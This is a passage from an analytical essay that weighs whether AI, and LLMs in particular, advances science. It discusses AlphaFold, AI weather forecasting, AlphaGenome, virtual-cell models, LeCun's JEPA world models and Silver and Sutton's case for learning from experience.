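This "knowledge extent" was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the contraction appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Individuals therefore have good reason to adopt it, even if their field studies a narrower range of topics as a result.

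The study compares research that uses AI with research that doesn't, excludes computer science, and mostly covers years before modern LLMs, so it can't measure whether LLMs are crowding out other kinds of AI. However, Hao and colleagues found that funding priority had almost no relation to which topics attracted AI, whereas the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. AlphaFold, which they mention in their introduction, is an example of AI going where data already exists. Choosing more projects in the same way could make the narrowing worse.

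They accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026), a later and more positive study, associates the use of AI with greater novelty and more citations, though the results depend heavily on how researchers use it. Papers that adapted AI to their subject, rather than just importing a tool, tended to introduce new objects of study. The two findings can both be right, since each paper may be more original than it would otherwise have been while the papers as a group concentrate on fewer topics.

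### The reply that AlphaFold was lucky in its problem

The main objection to the argument from AlphaFold is that protein structure was an unusually suitable problem. John Moult, a co-founder of the CASP contest, told Randolph that DeepMind chose a problem where it could show "whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Four conditions stand out:

- **Public data.** Experimenters had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank.
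- **A clear measure.** A predicted atom is either close to its true position or it isn't.
- **A blind test.** CASP prevented teams from fitting their methods to known answers.
- **Evolution's record.** Related sequences contained clues to which residues touch.

The data condition undermines the word "small" in the original argument. At Jumper's rough price of $100,000 per structure, determining the 132,000 experimental structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from again would cost about $13 billion, some thirteen times what AMI Labs has raised. DeepMind paid for a modest training run that used one of biology's most expensive data collections, which others had already paid for.

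Supporters of broader funding can fairly answer that people created these conditions. Biologists agreed to deposit protein structures in public, and Moult and others organised the blind test 26 years before AlphaFold 2 won it. If suitable problems are rare, that may partly be because few funders have paid to make them suitable.

A list of conditions based on a single success may also include some that were accidental. Looking at other fields helps separate the necessary conditions from the convenient ones.

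### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the clearest repeat of AlphaFold's success so far, even though it has no evolutionary record to learn from. The traditional method divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of physics to calculate how each box changes. AI models instead learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes. By Google's count, its 2023 model, GraphCast, beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on over 90 per cent of the cases and variables it tested. A year later, Google's GenCast beat the centre's set of multiple forecasts on 96 per cent of targets.

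These are a developer's scores for its own products, but the centre now runs AI models itself and has found similar results. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the errors of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS gives up to an extra day's notice. It is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength. The physics model still has a finer resolution, 9 km compared with 31 km for AIFS.

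Google DeepMind's latest system, WeatherNext 3, produces 64 possible futures for each forecast. To train it, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, minimised a standard penalty called the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happens. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. A forecast that gives equal chances to 18 °C and 22 °C is always off by 2 degrees, but its draws differ from each other by 2 degrees on average, so its penalty is $2-1=1$. A forecast that commits to 22 °C has a penalty of 2. The score rewards being close and punishes false confidence.

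So weather forecasting has a clear measure of success, and its blind test is even better than CASP, because forecasts can be checked every day against new weather that nobody could have trained on. The data are also excellent. WeatherNext 3 learned from records going back to 1959, mostly analyses, which combine observations with a physics model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere.

AI forecasts therefore still depend partly on physics models. The current version of AIFS for multiple forecasts, in use since May 2026, was trained on such analyses and takes its starting conditions from the physics system. ECMWF had to upgrade both on the same day because the previous AI version performed worse when it started from the new physics model's data. WeatherNext 3 reduces this dependence by taking in satellite images directly, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour, but it still needs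 the analyses.

Rasp and colleagues noticed that it had strong biases in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, and reduced them by filling in the missing measurements with values from the physics-based analyses.

The published gains for rain also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports short-range improvements in CRPS of up to 60 per cent against IMERG, a NASA satellite product, but only 10 per cent against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict IMERG, among other products, so some of the 60 per cent may come from reproducing IMERG's quirks. The 10 per cent is probably closer to the improvement people would notice.

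The results for cyclones are more impressive. Google DeepMind (2026) estimates that its specialised cyclone model improved forecasts of track and intensity by about as much as they had improved over the previous decade.

This success is also evidence against the idea that LLMs have deprived all other AI approaches of resources. Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026, at the height of its spending on LLMs.

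Weather forecasting suggests a broader condition than the one about evolution, which is that a specialised model needs an input containing enough information to work out the answer. AlphaFold's alignments mattered because they gave the network a great deal of indirect information about the protein's structure. The present state of the atmosphere does the same for a weather model, though it provides less information for longer forecasts.

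### Gene regulation

Only about 2 per cent of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest helps to control when and where cells use their genes, and many mutations linked to disease lie there. AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind model, takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of measurable features, such as how much RNA a cell will make from each gene. It assesses a mutation by comparing its predictions for the original and altered sequences.

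*AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025) reports that the model beat the best outside models on 22 of 24 tests of predicting features from a single sequence. In the final published results, according to *Genomics* (Nature Asia, 2026), it matched or beat its rivals on 25 of 26 separate tests on the effects of mutations. Many of the rivals specialise in one task. Training took four hours and half the computing power of DeepMind's previous model in this area, so a shortage of chips evidently wasn't the obstacle.

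The data again came mostly from other people's work. IBM describes an archive that laboratories built over decades, much of it with public money. Evolutionary data mattered less than in AlphaFold. In *AlphaGenome*, a conference keynote abstract, Kosiorek notes that the model learned from only two genomes, human and mouse. Thousands of laboratory measurements along each genome made up for the small number of genomes.

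These results make AlphaGenome only partly a second AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of experiments, whereas being best on 22 of 24 tests means AlphaGenome is better than other models, which may not be very good. One outside test was discouraging. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* measured whether individual mutations changed how strongly a piece of DNA could switch on a gene, then compared the results with AlphaGenome's predictions for RNA. The predictions scored 0.52 at distinguishing mutations that had an effect from those that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5.

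The test included only 29 mutations with an effect. It also used a laboratory technique that takes the DNA out of its normal surroundings, so it may be unfair to a model that learned from intact genomes. Across all its outputs, AlphaGenome did somewhat better, flagging 62 per cent of the mutations that had an effect but also 47 per cent of those that didn't. It is still far from accurate enough to replace the experiment.

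Avsec and Latysheva acknowledge other limits. The model struggles with control regions more than 100,000 letters from the gene they affect, and DeepMind hasn't validated it for predicting traits from a person's own genome. Many traits and diseases also depend on development and surroundings, which a DNA sequence doesn't record, so the sequence alone isn't enough to predict them fully.

### Virtual cells

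The most ambitious projects in this area aim to build a "virtual cell". Palla notes in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that in practice the term usually means a model that predicts how a cell's gene activity will change after someone alters a gene or adds a chemical. A good model could let drug companies test thousands of treatments on a computer.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple alternatives. Five of the seven were foundation models, which learn from a broad collection of data before anyone adapts them to a task. To predict the effect of altering genes A and B together, one simple alternative just adds up their separate effects:

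$$\hat y_{AB}=y_0+(y_A-y_0)+(y_B-y_0).$$

Here $y_0$ is a gene's activity in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after each change alone. If changing A raises it by 1 unit and changing B raises it by 2, the prediction for both is a rise of 3. The formula uses no biological knowledge, and it can't predict when two changes will amplify or cancel each other. Those cases were the main reason to want a more sophisticated model, but none of the seven models beat the simple methods. preLights, a site where scientists discuss preprints, describes a similar result for single changes, where the deep-learning models scGPT and GEARS did not outperform a simple linear model.

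Other researchers dispute the choice of measure. One popular measure correlates the predicted changes from untreated cells with the measured changes. But nearly every intervention may alter cells in a common way, for example by stressing them, in which case a model that always predicts the average response scores well without using any information about the particular gene. Workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) present two proposed remedies. One compares each prediction with the average response instead of with untreated cells. The other, from Miller and colleagues, uses measures that clearly separate good reference predictions from useless ones, and by those measures the deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines.

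Even if Miller and colleagues are right, beating an uninformative baseline is a very low bar. The Virtual Cell Challenge, an open contest, didn't settle the matter. LaPierre, who competed, reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that none of his elaborate deep-learning methods beat his own simple statistical one. The second- and third-placed teams also seem to have used relatively simple models on measurements averaged over many cells. The winner combined such averages with an existing foundation model. After the contest, LaPierre was unsure which measures the field should use.

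The most basic problem is probably the lack of an agreed measure, since a blind test is of little use until people agree on how to mark it. The data are also more limited than they look, because a dataset can contain an enormous number of cells but cover very few interventions. Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, which gives about 200 million possible pairs to alter, and the result can differ between cell types.

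### Which unsolved problems are suitable

The three fields suggest that good measurements, an agreed measure and an informative input are essential. Evolution's record is one source of information among several. A formal blind contest is useful, but the weather provides one for free. Some important open problems compare like this:

| Problem | Measured examples | Agreed test | Information in the input |
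|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and storms a few days ahead | Plentiful, with regional gaps | Yes, every day | Good, but fades with time |
| How a drug-like molecule binds to a protein | Few in public, more inside companies | Yes | Good |
| How an antibody binds to its target | Limited | Yes | Fair, without matched mutations |
| The shape of an RNA molecule | Very few | Yes | Fair |
| How a cell responds to altered genes | Many cells, few combinations | Disputed | Unclear |
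| Disease risk from a person's genome | Many genomes | Yes, but slow | Incomplete |
| Which protein a new drug should target | Few clear successes | Slow and costly | Poor |

Further progress is most likely in local weather forecasting. Drug binding is perhaps the best candidate for another AlphaFold, since it has a clear measure of success and mainly lacks data. A consortium called LIGAND-AI is already trying to supply that data. IBM says it has 18 partners and a budget of more than €60 million, and plans to publish data on how small molecules bind to thousands of proteins. The project is serious, but its budget is less than 1 per cent of what it would cost to determine AlphaFold's training structures again.

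None of this guarantees a breakthrough. Ben-Tal (2026) thinks that the computational study of large biological molecules advanced more in the last five years than in the previous five decades, but that the field may have reached a plateau.

The strong claim about underfunding is therefore most convincing for measurements. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGenome needed little computing power compared with LLMs, so diverting chips from chatbots would do little for similar problems. At $100,000 per structure, a billion dollars would pay for 10,000 new structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. It might pay for considerably more, because a laboratory that has learned to crystallise a protein can often test many molecules using the same kind of crystal.

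## The case for world models and for learning from experience

Better measurements might produce another AlphaFold, but Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver want to build general AI, and they think LLMs are at best a step towards it. LeCun objects that LLMs learn mostly from text, and Sutton and Silver that they learn mostly by imitating people. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wrote the essay "The Bitter Lesson", and Silver helped create DeepMind's game-playing systems. All three are working on alternatives, so experiments can eventually show whether they are right.

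### How much a child sees

LeCun often supports his view with an estimate of how much data a small child takes in. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes one version. A big LLM learns from about $10^{14}$ bytes of text, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the capacity of the optic nerve at roughly one megabyte per second. That gives

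$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 5.8\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes},$$

which he rounds up to $10^{14}$. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. He was still making the comparison in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

The arithmetic is correct. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 17.5 trillion words in 400,000 years, which works out at 5.7 bytes per word, about right for English. But this only shows that the child has seen roughly as much data as the LLM has read. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an older version of the comparison, in which the child had seen 50 times more. That version assumed 20 megabytes per second for both eyes together and a smaller collection of text. The comparison is weak evidence because its result can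 change from "50 times more" to "about the same".

Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. An hour of staring at a wall sends 3.6 gigabytes down the optic nerve by LeCun's estimate, while a textbook page of 3 kilobytes can sum up a century of experiments. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but sees this as an advantage, because a model can only learn to fill in a missing part of a scene if the rest contains clues. Even so, people who are blind from birth grow up with full human intelligence, so the bytes from the optic nerve aren't essential. This doesn't show that text is enough, because blind people also learn from touch, sound and movement.

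LeCun argues more convincingly that text often leaves out what everyone can see, such as how a wet glass slides across a tilted tray, because people seldom write it down. One reply is that many leading LLMs now take images and some take video. LeCun's objection to cutting video into tokens still applies to them, but that objection is about how a model should learn from video, which can't be resolved by counting bytes.

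His second criticism, in the lecture that Brown University reported, was that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called "a very bad way to produce an action". Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because LLMs can often correctly predict what will happen when a program deletes a certain file. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, says that LLMs seem to have an internal model of the world, though it adds that not everyone agrees.

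The criticism is more convincing when applied to how an agent chooses its actions. An LLM agent usually generates its next action the same way it generates its next sentence, and nothing requires it to forecast the results of several possible actions and pick the best. Reinforcement learning can still teach it good choices, because the training strengthens whatever led to success, with or without a forecast. LeCun's former team at Meta has tested on robots whether explicit prediction leads to better actions.

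### Predicting in a learned space

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, describes a large version for video.

The first step is to encode the video. The software cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and a transformer called the encoder turns each block into a list of numbers, or embedding. These lists, which have 1,408 numbers each in the largest model, are meaningless at the start of training.

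To make them meaningful, the software hides some of the blocks and a second network, the predictor, works out what the encoder would have produced for them. It never tries to reconstruct the hidden pixels. The penalty is

$$\left\lVert P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}\left(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\right)\right\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip and $y$ is the full clip. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta$ marks where the hidden blocks are. The double bars mean adding up the differences between the two lists of numbers.

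Suppose the clip shows a ball rolling across a lawn. A model that predicts pixels is penalized for every blade of grass it puts in the wrong place, even though nobody could predict them all. A JEPA encoder can leave the grass out of its embeddings and keep the ball's path. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

The freedom to leave things out creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder turned every clip into a list of zeros, the predictor could guess zeros and earn a perfect score without learning anything. An LLM can't cheat in this way because the next word of a real text is fixed. V-JEPA 2 therefore takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ slowly follow those of the first:

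$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta,$$

with $m$ slightly below 1. The "sg" in the penalty stands for "stop gradient", which means that training may improve the prediction but may not move the target towards it. This prevents collapse in practice, though the formula itself doesn't rule it out. LeJEPA, a version that Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, has a more direct remedy. It adds a penalty unless the embeddings of many different inputs spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, and a list of zeros has no spread at all.

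So far the model has been trained only on video. To train it to predict the effects of actions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm moved between frames. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation and one for the gripper. The new predictor takes the current embedding and a possible action, and estimates the embedding of the next frame.

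The robot can then plan. A person supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into an embedding $z_g$. The software looks for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to it:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\left\lVert P(a;\,s,z)-z_g\right\rVert_1 ,$$

where $s$ is the arm's current position and $z$ is the embedding of the current camera image. The search starts with hundreds of random actions, keeps the best, draws new ones from around them and repeats this about ten times. The arm carries out the first action of the plan, the camera takes another picture and the search begins again.

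LeCun's alternative has more in common with an LLM than one would expect from the public argument. Both the encoder and the predictor are transformers, the blocks of video are tokens, and the robot's predictor generates each new frame from the previous ones. It is almost a language model in Andrej Karpathy's broad sense of the term. It differs mainly in that it predicts learned embeddings, while an LLM assigns probabilities to a fixed list of tokens.

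### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier robot model that learned to copy recorded movements and doesn't predict their results. These are the success rates:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
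| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so chance could easily move a score of 65 per cent by 10 points either way. Most of the gaps are much larger than that, and they support LeCun's claim that predicting consequences helps, particularly as Octo was first trained on over a million recorded robot movements, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on only about 23,000.

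The second comparison was with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos moved the arm to the right position in 80 per cent of trials but never picked up an object and put it elsewhere. It also took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. This is good evidence that predicting embeddings takes much less computation than predicting pictures. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are better, because Cosmos searched less thoroughly and, as far as Assran and colleagues know, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

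Neither rival represents the best that LLM developers can do. Engineers build many robot models by taking an LLM that has also learned from images and training it to produce movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, outputs movements as tokens, as an LLM does with words. JEPA's win over Octo doesn't show how it would do against a strong model of that kind trained on the same robot data.

V-JEPA 2 also had a lot of human help. To move a cup, it was given goal pictures of the arm holding the cup, the cup near its destination and the finished job, and it switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos it looked only one action ahead, so the people who took the pictures had done most of the planning. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options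 at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three actions but $10^{18}$ sequences of 18, the number of steps in the cup task. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

Outside robotics, V-JEPA 2 did well at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system, which was built on an LLM and had 8 billion weights. Even a version of V-JEPA 2 with 300 million weights beat that system. Accuracy fell when the model predicted further ahead.

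These results don't fit well with LeCun's comparison of bytes. V-JEPA 2's training collection contained more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old in his comparison has been awake, yet a four-year-old can pick up a box more reliably. This may be an argument for learning by acting, since a child also moves, touches things and chooses where to look. But it does show that a large supply of video isn't enough. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the model's average score on six recognition tests by just one percentage point.

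V-JEPA 2 can't hold a conversation or write a program, and no alternative has yet shown anything like the range of an LLM. But nobody has tried JEPA at the same scale. Based on the training times Assran and colleagues give, the largest V-JEPA 2 model took the equivalent of about seven years on a single A100 chip, or about $7\times10^{22}$ FLOP at peak speed. That is around a five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model. To answer questions about videos, the researchers joined the encoder to an LLM, and the combination set records for its size. Someone who believes in LLMs could fairly describe that as an LLM with better vision.

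### Work since LeCun left Meta

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had no product or research results of its own when it launched in early 2026, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out. Some of its engineers had worked with him on VL-JEPA, a model of images and language from December 2025. VL-JEPA reportedly matches the best models of about its size with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability.

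The newer work from LeCun's group is more theoretical. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two preprints from May 2026. In the first, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero asked whether a JEPA model discovers the true variables behind a scene, such as an object's position and speed, or only a convenient pattern. They proved that LeJEPA recovers the true variables, apart from a rotation, if those variables follow a bell curve and the data cover the possibilities evenly. Given their assumptions about how the world changes over time, this result holds only for the bell curve. Under the same conditions, planning with the learned variables produces the same actions as planning with the true ones.

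They then tried LeJEPA on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the training images covered all the joint angles evenly, the model's embeddings accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the true angles. When the images came from an arm that had learned to pursue goals, the figure never rose above 50 per cent.

Real data will often fail the conditions of the proof. A door is either open or shut, so its state doesn't follow a bell curve, and a robot doing a job repeats a few useful movements. The theorem is useful mainly as a guide to what kind of data engineers should collect. It doesn't guarantee that any existing model has learned how the world works, and current models proved brittle in the second preprint's stress test.

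Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads world models at the company, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

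LeBrun also predicted that every company would soon call itself a world model company to raise money. The term already covers designs that LeCun rejects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that learns from text, images, video and 3D data and generates up to a minute of video, and the company reports that it keeps improving with more training compute. If models like Atlas prove the best way for robots to plan, LeCun will have been right that world models are needed but wrong about how to build them.

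### The limits of imitation

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are concerned less with text itself than with imitation. They accept that an LLM can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, a far wider range of tasks than earlier reinforcement learning achieved. But they argue that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know. They also think developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model.

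They give a historical example. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. More writing from the same period would not have taken any of these systems to the next stage. People got there by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds.

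This argument is persuasive about pure imitation, but the limit that Silver and Sutton describe is much higher than it first sounds, because it applies to humanity's knowledge as a whole. No single person has read all of medicine, chemistry and law, so a perfect imitator of everyone could surpass each individual by combining what different people know.

Human feedback can also limit what a system learns. If an expert grades cake recipes only by reading them, the system learns to write recipes that look good to the expert, and it can't learn from an excellent idea that the expert dismisses. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. That reward still comes from a person, but it measures a result in the world, so they call it "grounded". Exam marks, heart rates and the strength of a new material are also grounded rewards.

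They also want agents to learn over months or years, whereas chatbots typically retain nothing from a conversation after it ends. Fellous and colleagues make the same criticism. An LLM's weights change during training and then stay fixed while people use it. Attempts to keep updating them tend to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### Self-play in AlphaZero

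The best evidence that a system can learn without imitating anyone comes from games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that Silver helped create, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games to copy.

Its network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from $-1$ for a loss to $1$ for a win. Before each move, a search program uses these guesses to explore promising lines of play. The share of its attention that each move ends up with, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Once the game finishes with result $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

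$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a .$$

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that the move wins a piece and spends 60 per cent of its effort on it. Training then raises the probability towards 0.6. In later games the search starts from better guesses, so it can find even better moves, which the network learns in turn. The second term is the same kind of penalty that an LLM receives for a wrong guess about the next token, except that AlphaZero's target comes from its own search rather than from human text.

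The opponent is always as strong as AlphaZero, so the games are never too easy or too hard to learn from. AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Silver and Sutton add that it kept improving with a larger network, more games and more time per move.

They also acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero didn't carry their success over from simulations to the real world. A medical researcher has none of the advantages AlphaZero had in chess. The rules of chess provide a perfect world model, so AlphaZero could always determine what position a move would lead to and who had won. It could also easily play millions of games.

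AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system for mathematics, shows how much the last one matters. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks every step. If each of those attempts had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed 274 years.

Silver and Sutton answer that an agent can build a world model and practise inside it, which brings their programme close to LeCun's. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, already learned its own model of each game. However, an agent pursuing goals mostly collects data about the situations its current strategy leads to, and in the arm experiment by Klindt and colleagues, the LeJEPA model learned the true state poorly from that kind of data. An agent that learns from experience therefore has to spend some of its time exploring for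 no immediate benefit.

### Whether LLMs already learn from experience

One could reply to Silver and Sutton that LLM developers have already taken their advice, since reinforcement learning on checkable problems lets models learn from results. Silver and Sutton anticipated this in their April 2025 essay, where they note that the change may have begun "even for the large language models". They believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already powerful enough. They also define learning broadly enough to include adapting to feedback within a single long input. By that definition, an LLM that keeps good notes on its past work is learning from experience, even though its weights never change.

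AlphaProof also supports combining human knowledge with experience, because it began with human proofs. So the essay makes a strong case for adding experience to LLMs, but a much weaker one for starting without human knowledge.

Silver has since gone further, arguing at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, according to Physics World, that giving a system the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". It also reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think LLMs can go a long way.

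Ineffable's news so far has mostly been about equipment and people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, running on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that in September it recruited six senior colleagues, at least three of whom had worked with Silver on DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Kahn writes that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Those methods are impressive, but they didn't transfer from games to the real world, so the company needs something new.

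Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". They aim to build a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

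Fellous and colleagues go further than either company and suggest that general intelligence needs a body, simulated or physical. They point out that every agreed example of intelligence has one. But those examples are also all made of living cells, so we can't tell from them which shared features are necessary.

### Marcus and explicit symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks the missing ingredient is explicit symbols, meaning rules and variables like those in ordinary software. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises the argument he made with Ernest Davis in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns isn't enough to combine familiar ideas in new ways as reliably as people do. Once you understand the rule $x+y=y+x$, you can apply it to numbers you have never seen, whereas a network that has only seen examples may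 fail on unusual ones. Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks for perception with symbolic systems for exact reasoning. AlphaProof fits this description quite well, since its network proposes steps in a formal language and a symbolic program checks them. So does an LLM that writes a short program to do a calculation. These examples support Marcus's view that symbols are useful, but they also weaken it as an objection to LLMs, because developers can add symbols as a tool without replacing the LLM.

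### What would vindicate each programme

A robot that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen would support LeCun's view if it planned dozens of steps with a JEPA model, without anyone supplying pictures of the intermediate stages, and clearly beat a robot built on an LLM with similar data and computing power. If the JEPA robot won only because it had more robot data, the result would be little evidence for the design. If it relied on an LLM to understand its instructions, which is close to what Assran and colleagues suggest as a next step, both sides would count the result as support for their view.

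Such a robot still wouldn't prove that LLMs can't lead to general AI. For that, LLM-based systems would have to keep failing at physical tasks as they grew and learned from more video. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years people might, at best, be convinced they are on a good path towards human-level intelligence. The lack of a kitchen robot in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against him.

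For Silver, the decisive result would be an agent that starts without human text, works out a large body of known science or mathematics, and then adds something that experts can confirm is new. Another superhuman game player wouldn't be enough, since AlphaZero has already shown that an agent can reach that level without human data when the rules are exact. If an LLM makes the discovery after long practice with experiments, that would support the 2025 essay's case for learning from experience but suggest that avoiding human data was unnecessary.

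Oak Lab could run a more modest test by comparing its agent with an LLM that keeps notes but has fixed weights, over a year of changing jobs. Sutton and Javed would have a strong case if their agent kept improving and retained its old skills after the LLM had stopped improving.

To support his case, Marcus needs a hybrid that beats a plain network on problems that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. The hybrid would also have to stay ahead as the plain network grows, because if more training closed the gap, that would suggest the network had only needed more examples.

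## The case that language models will carry most further progress

Supporters of LLMs expect more training to close gaps like that one, as it has closed many others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out an ambitious version of this view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He has in mind an AI that would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and inventing methods, rather than a series of specialised systems like AlphaFold. He expects it to resemble today's LLMs, though he allows that its architecture could differ. Such an AI would use specialised predictors as tools, or build its own.

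### One model for many tasks

A better AlphaFold helps people who study biological molecules, but a better LLM can help programmers, lawyers and biologists at the same time, so a developer can spend far more on improving the LLM and still recover the cost.

Dhar and colleagues offer a statistical argument for breadth as well. Suppose a model learns one task from $m$ examples. Its error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples by at most roughly

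$$\sqrt{\frac{C+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ measures how flexible the model is and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If the model learns $n$ tasks together, the bound shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. A hundred tasks make the guarantee ten times tighter.

That only helps if the tasks have something in common. For networks as large as LLMs, such bounds are also usually too loose to predict real errors. Drafting contracts probably teaches a model very little about where a protein's atoms go. Dhar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, didn't necessarily do better when people compared chatbots' answers. So the economic argument for a single model is strong, but improving one skill doesn't automatically improve the others.

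### What better prediction costs

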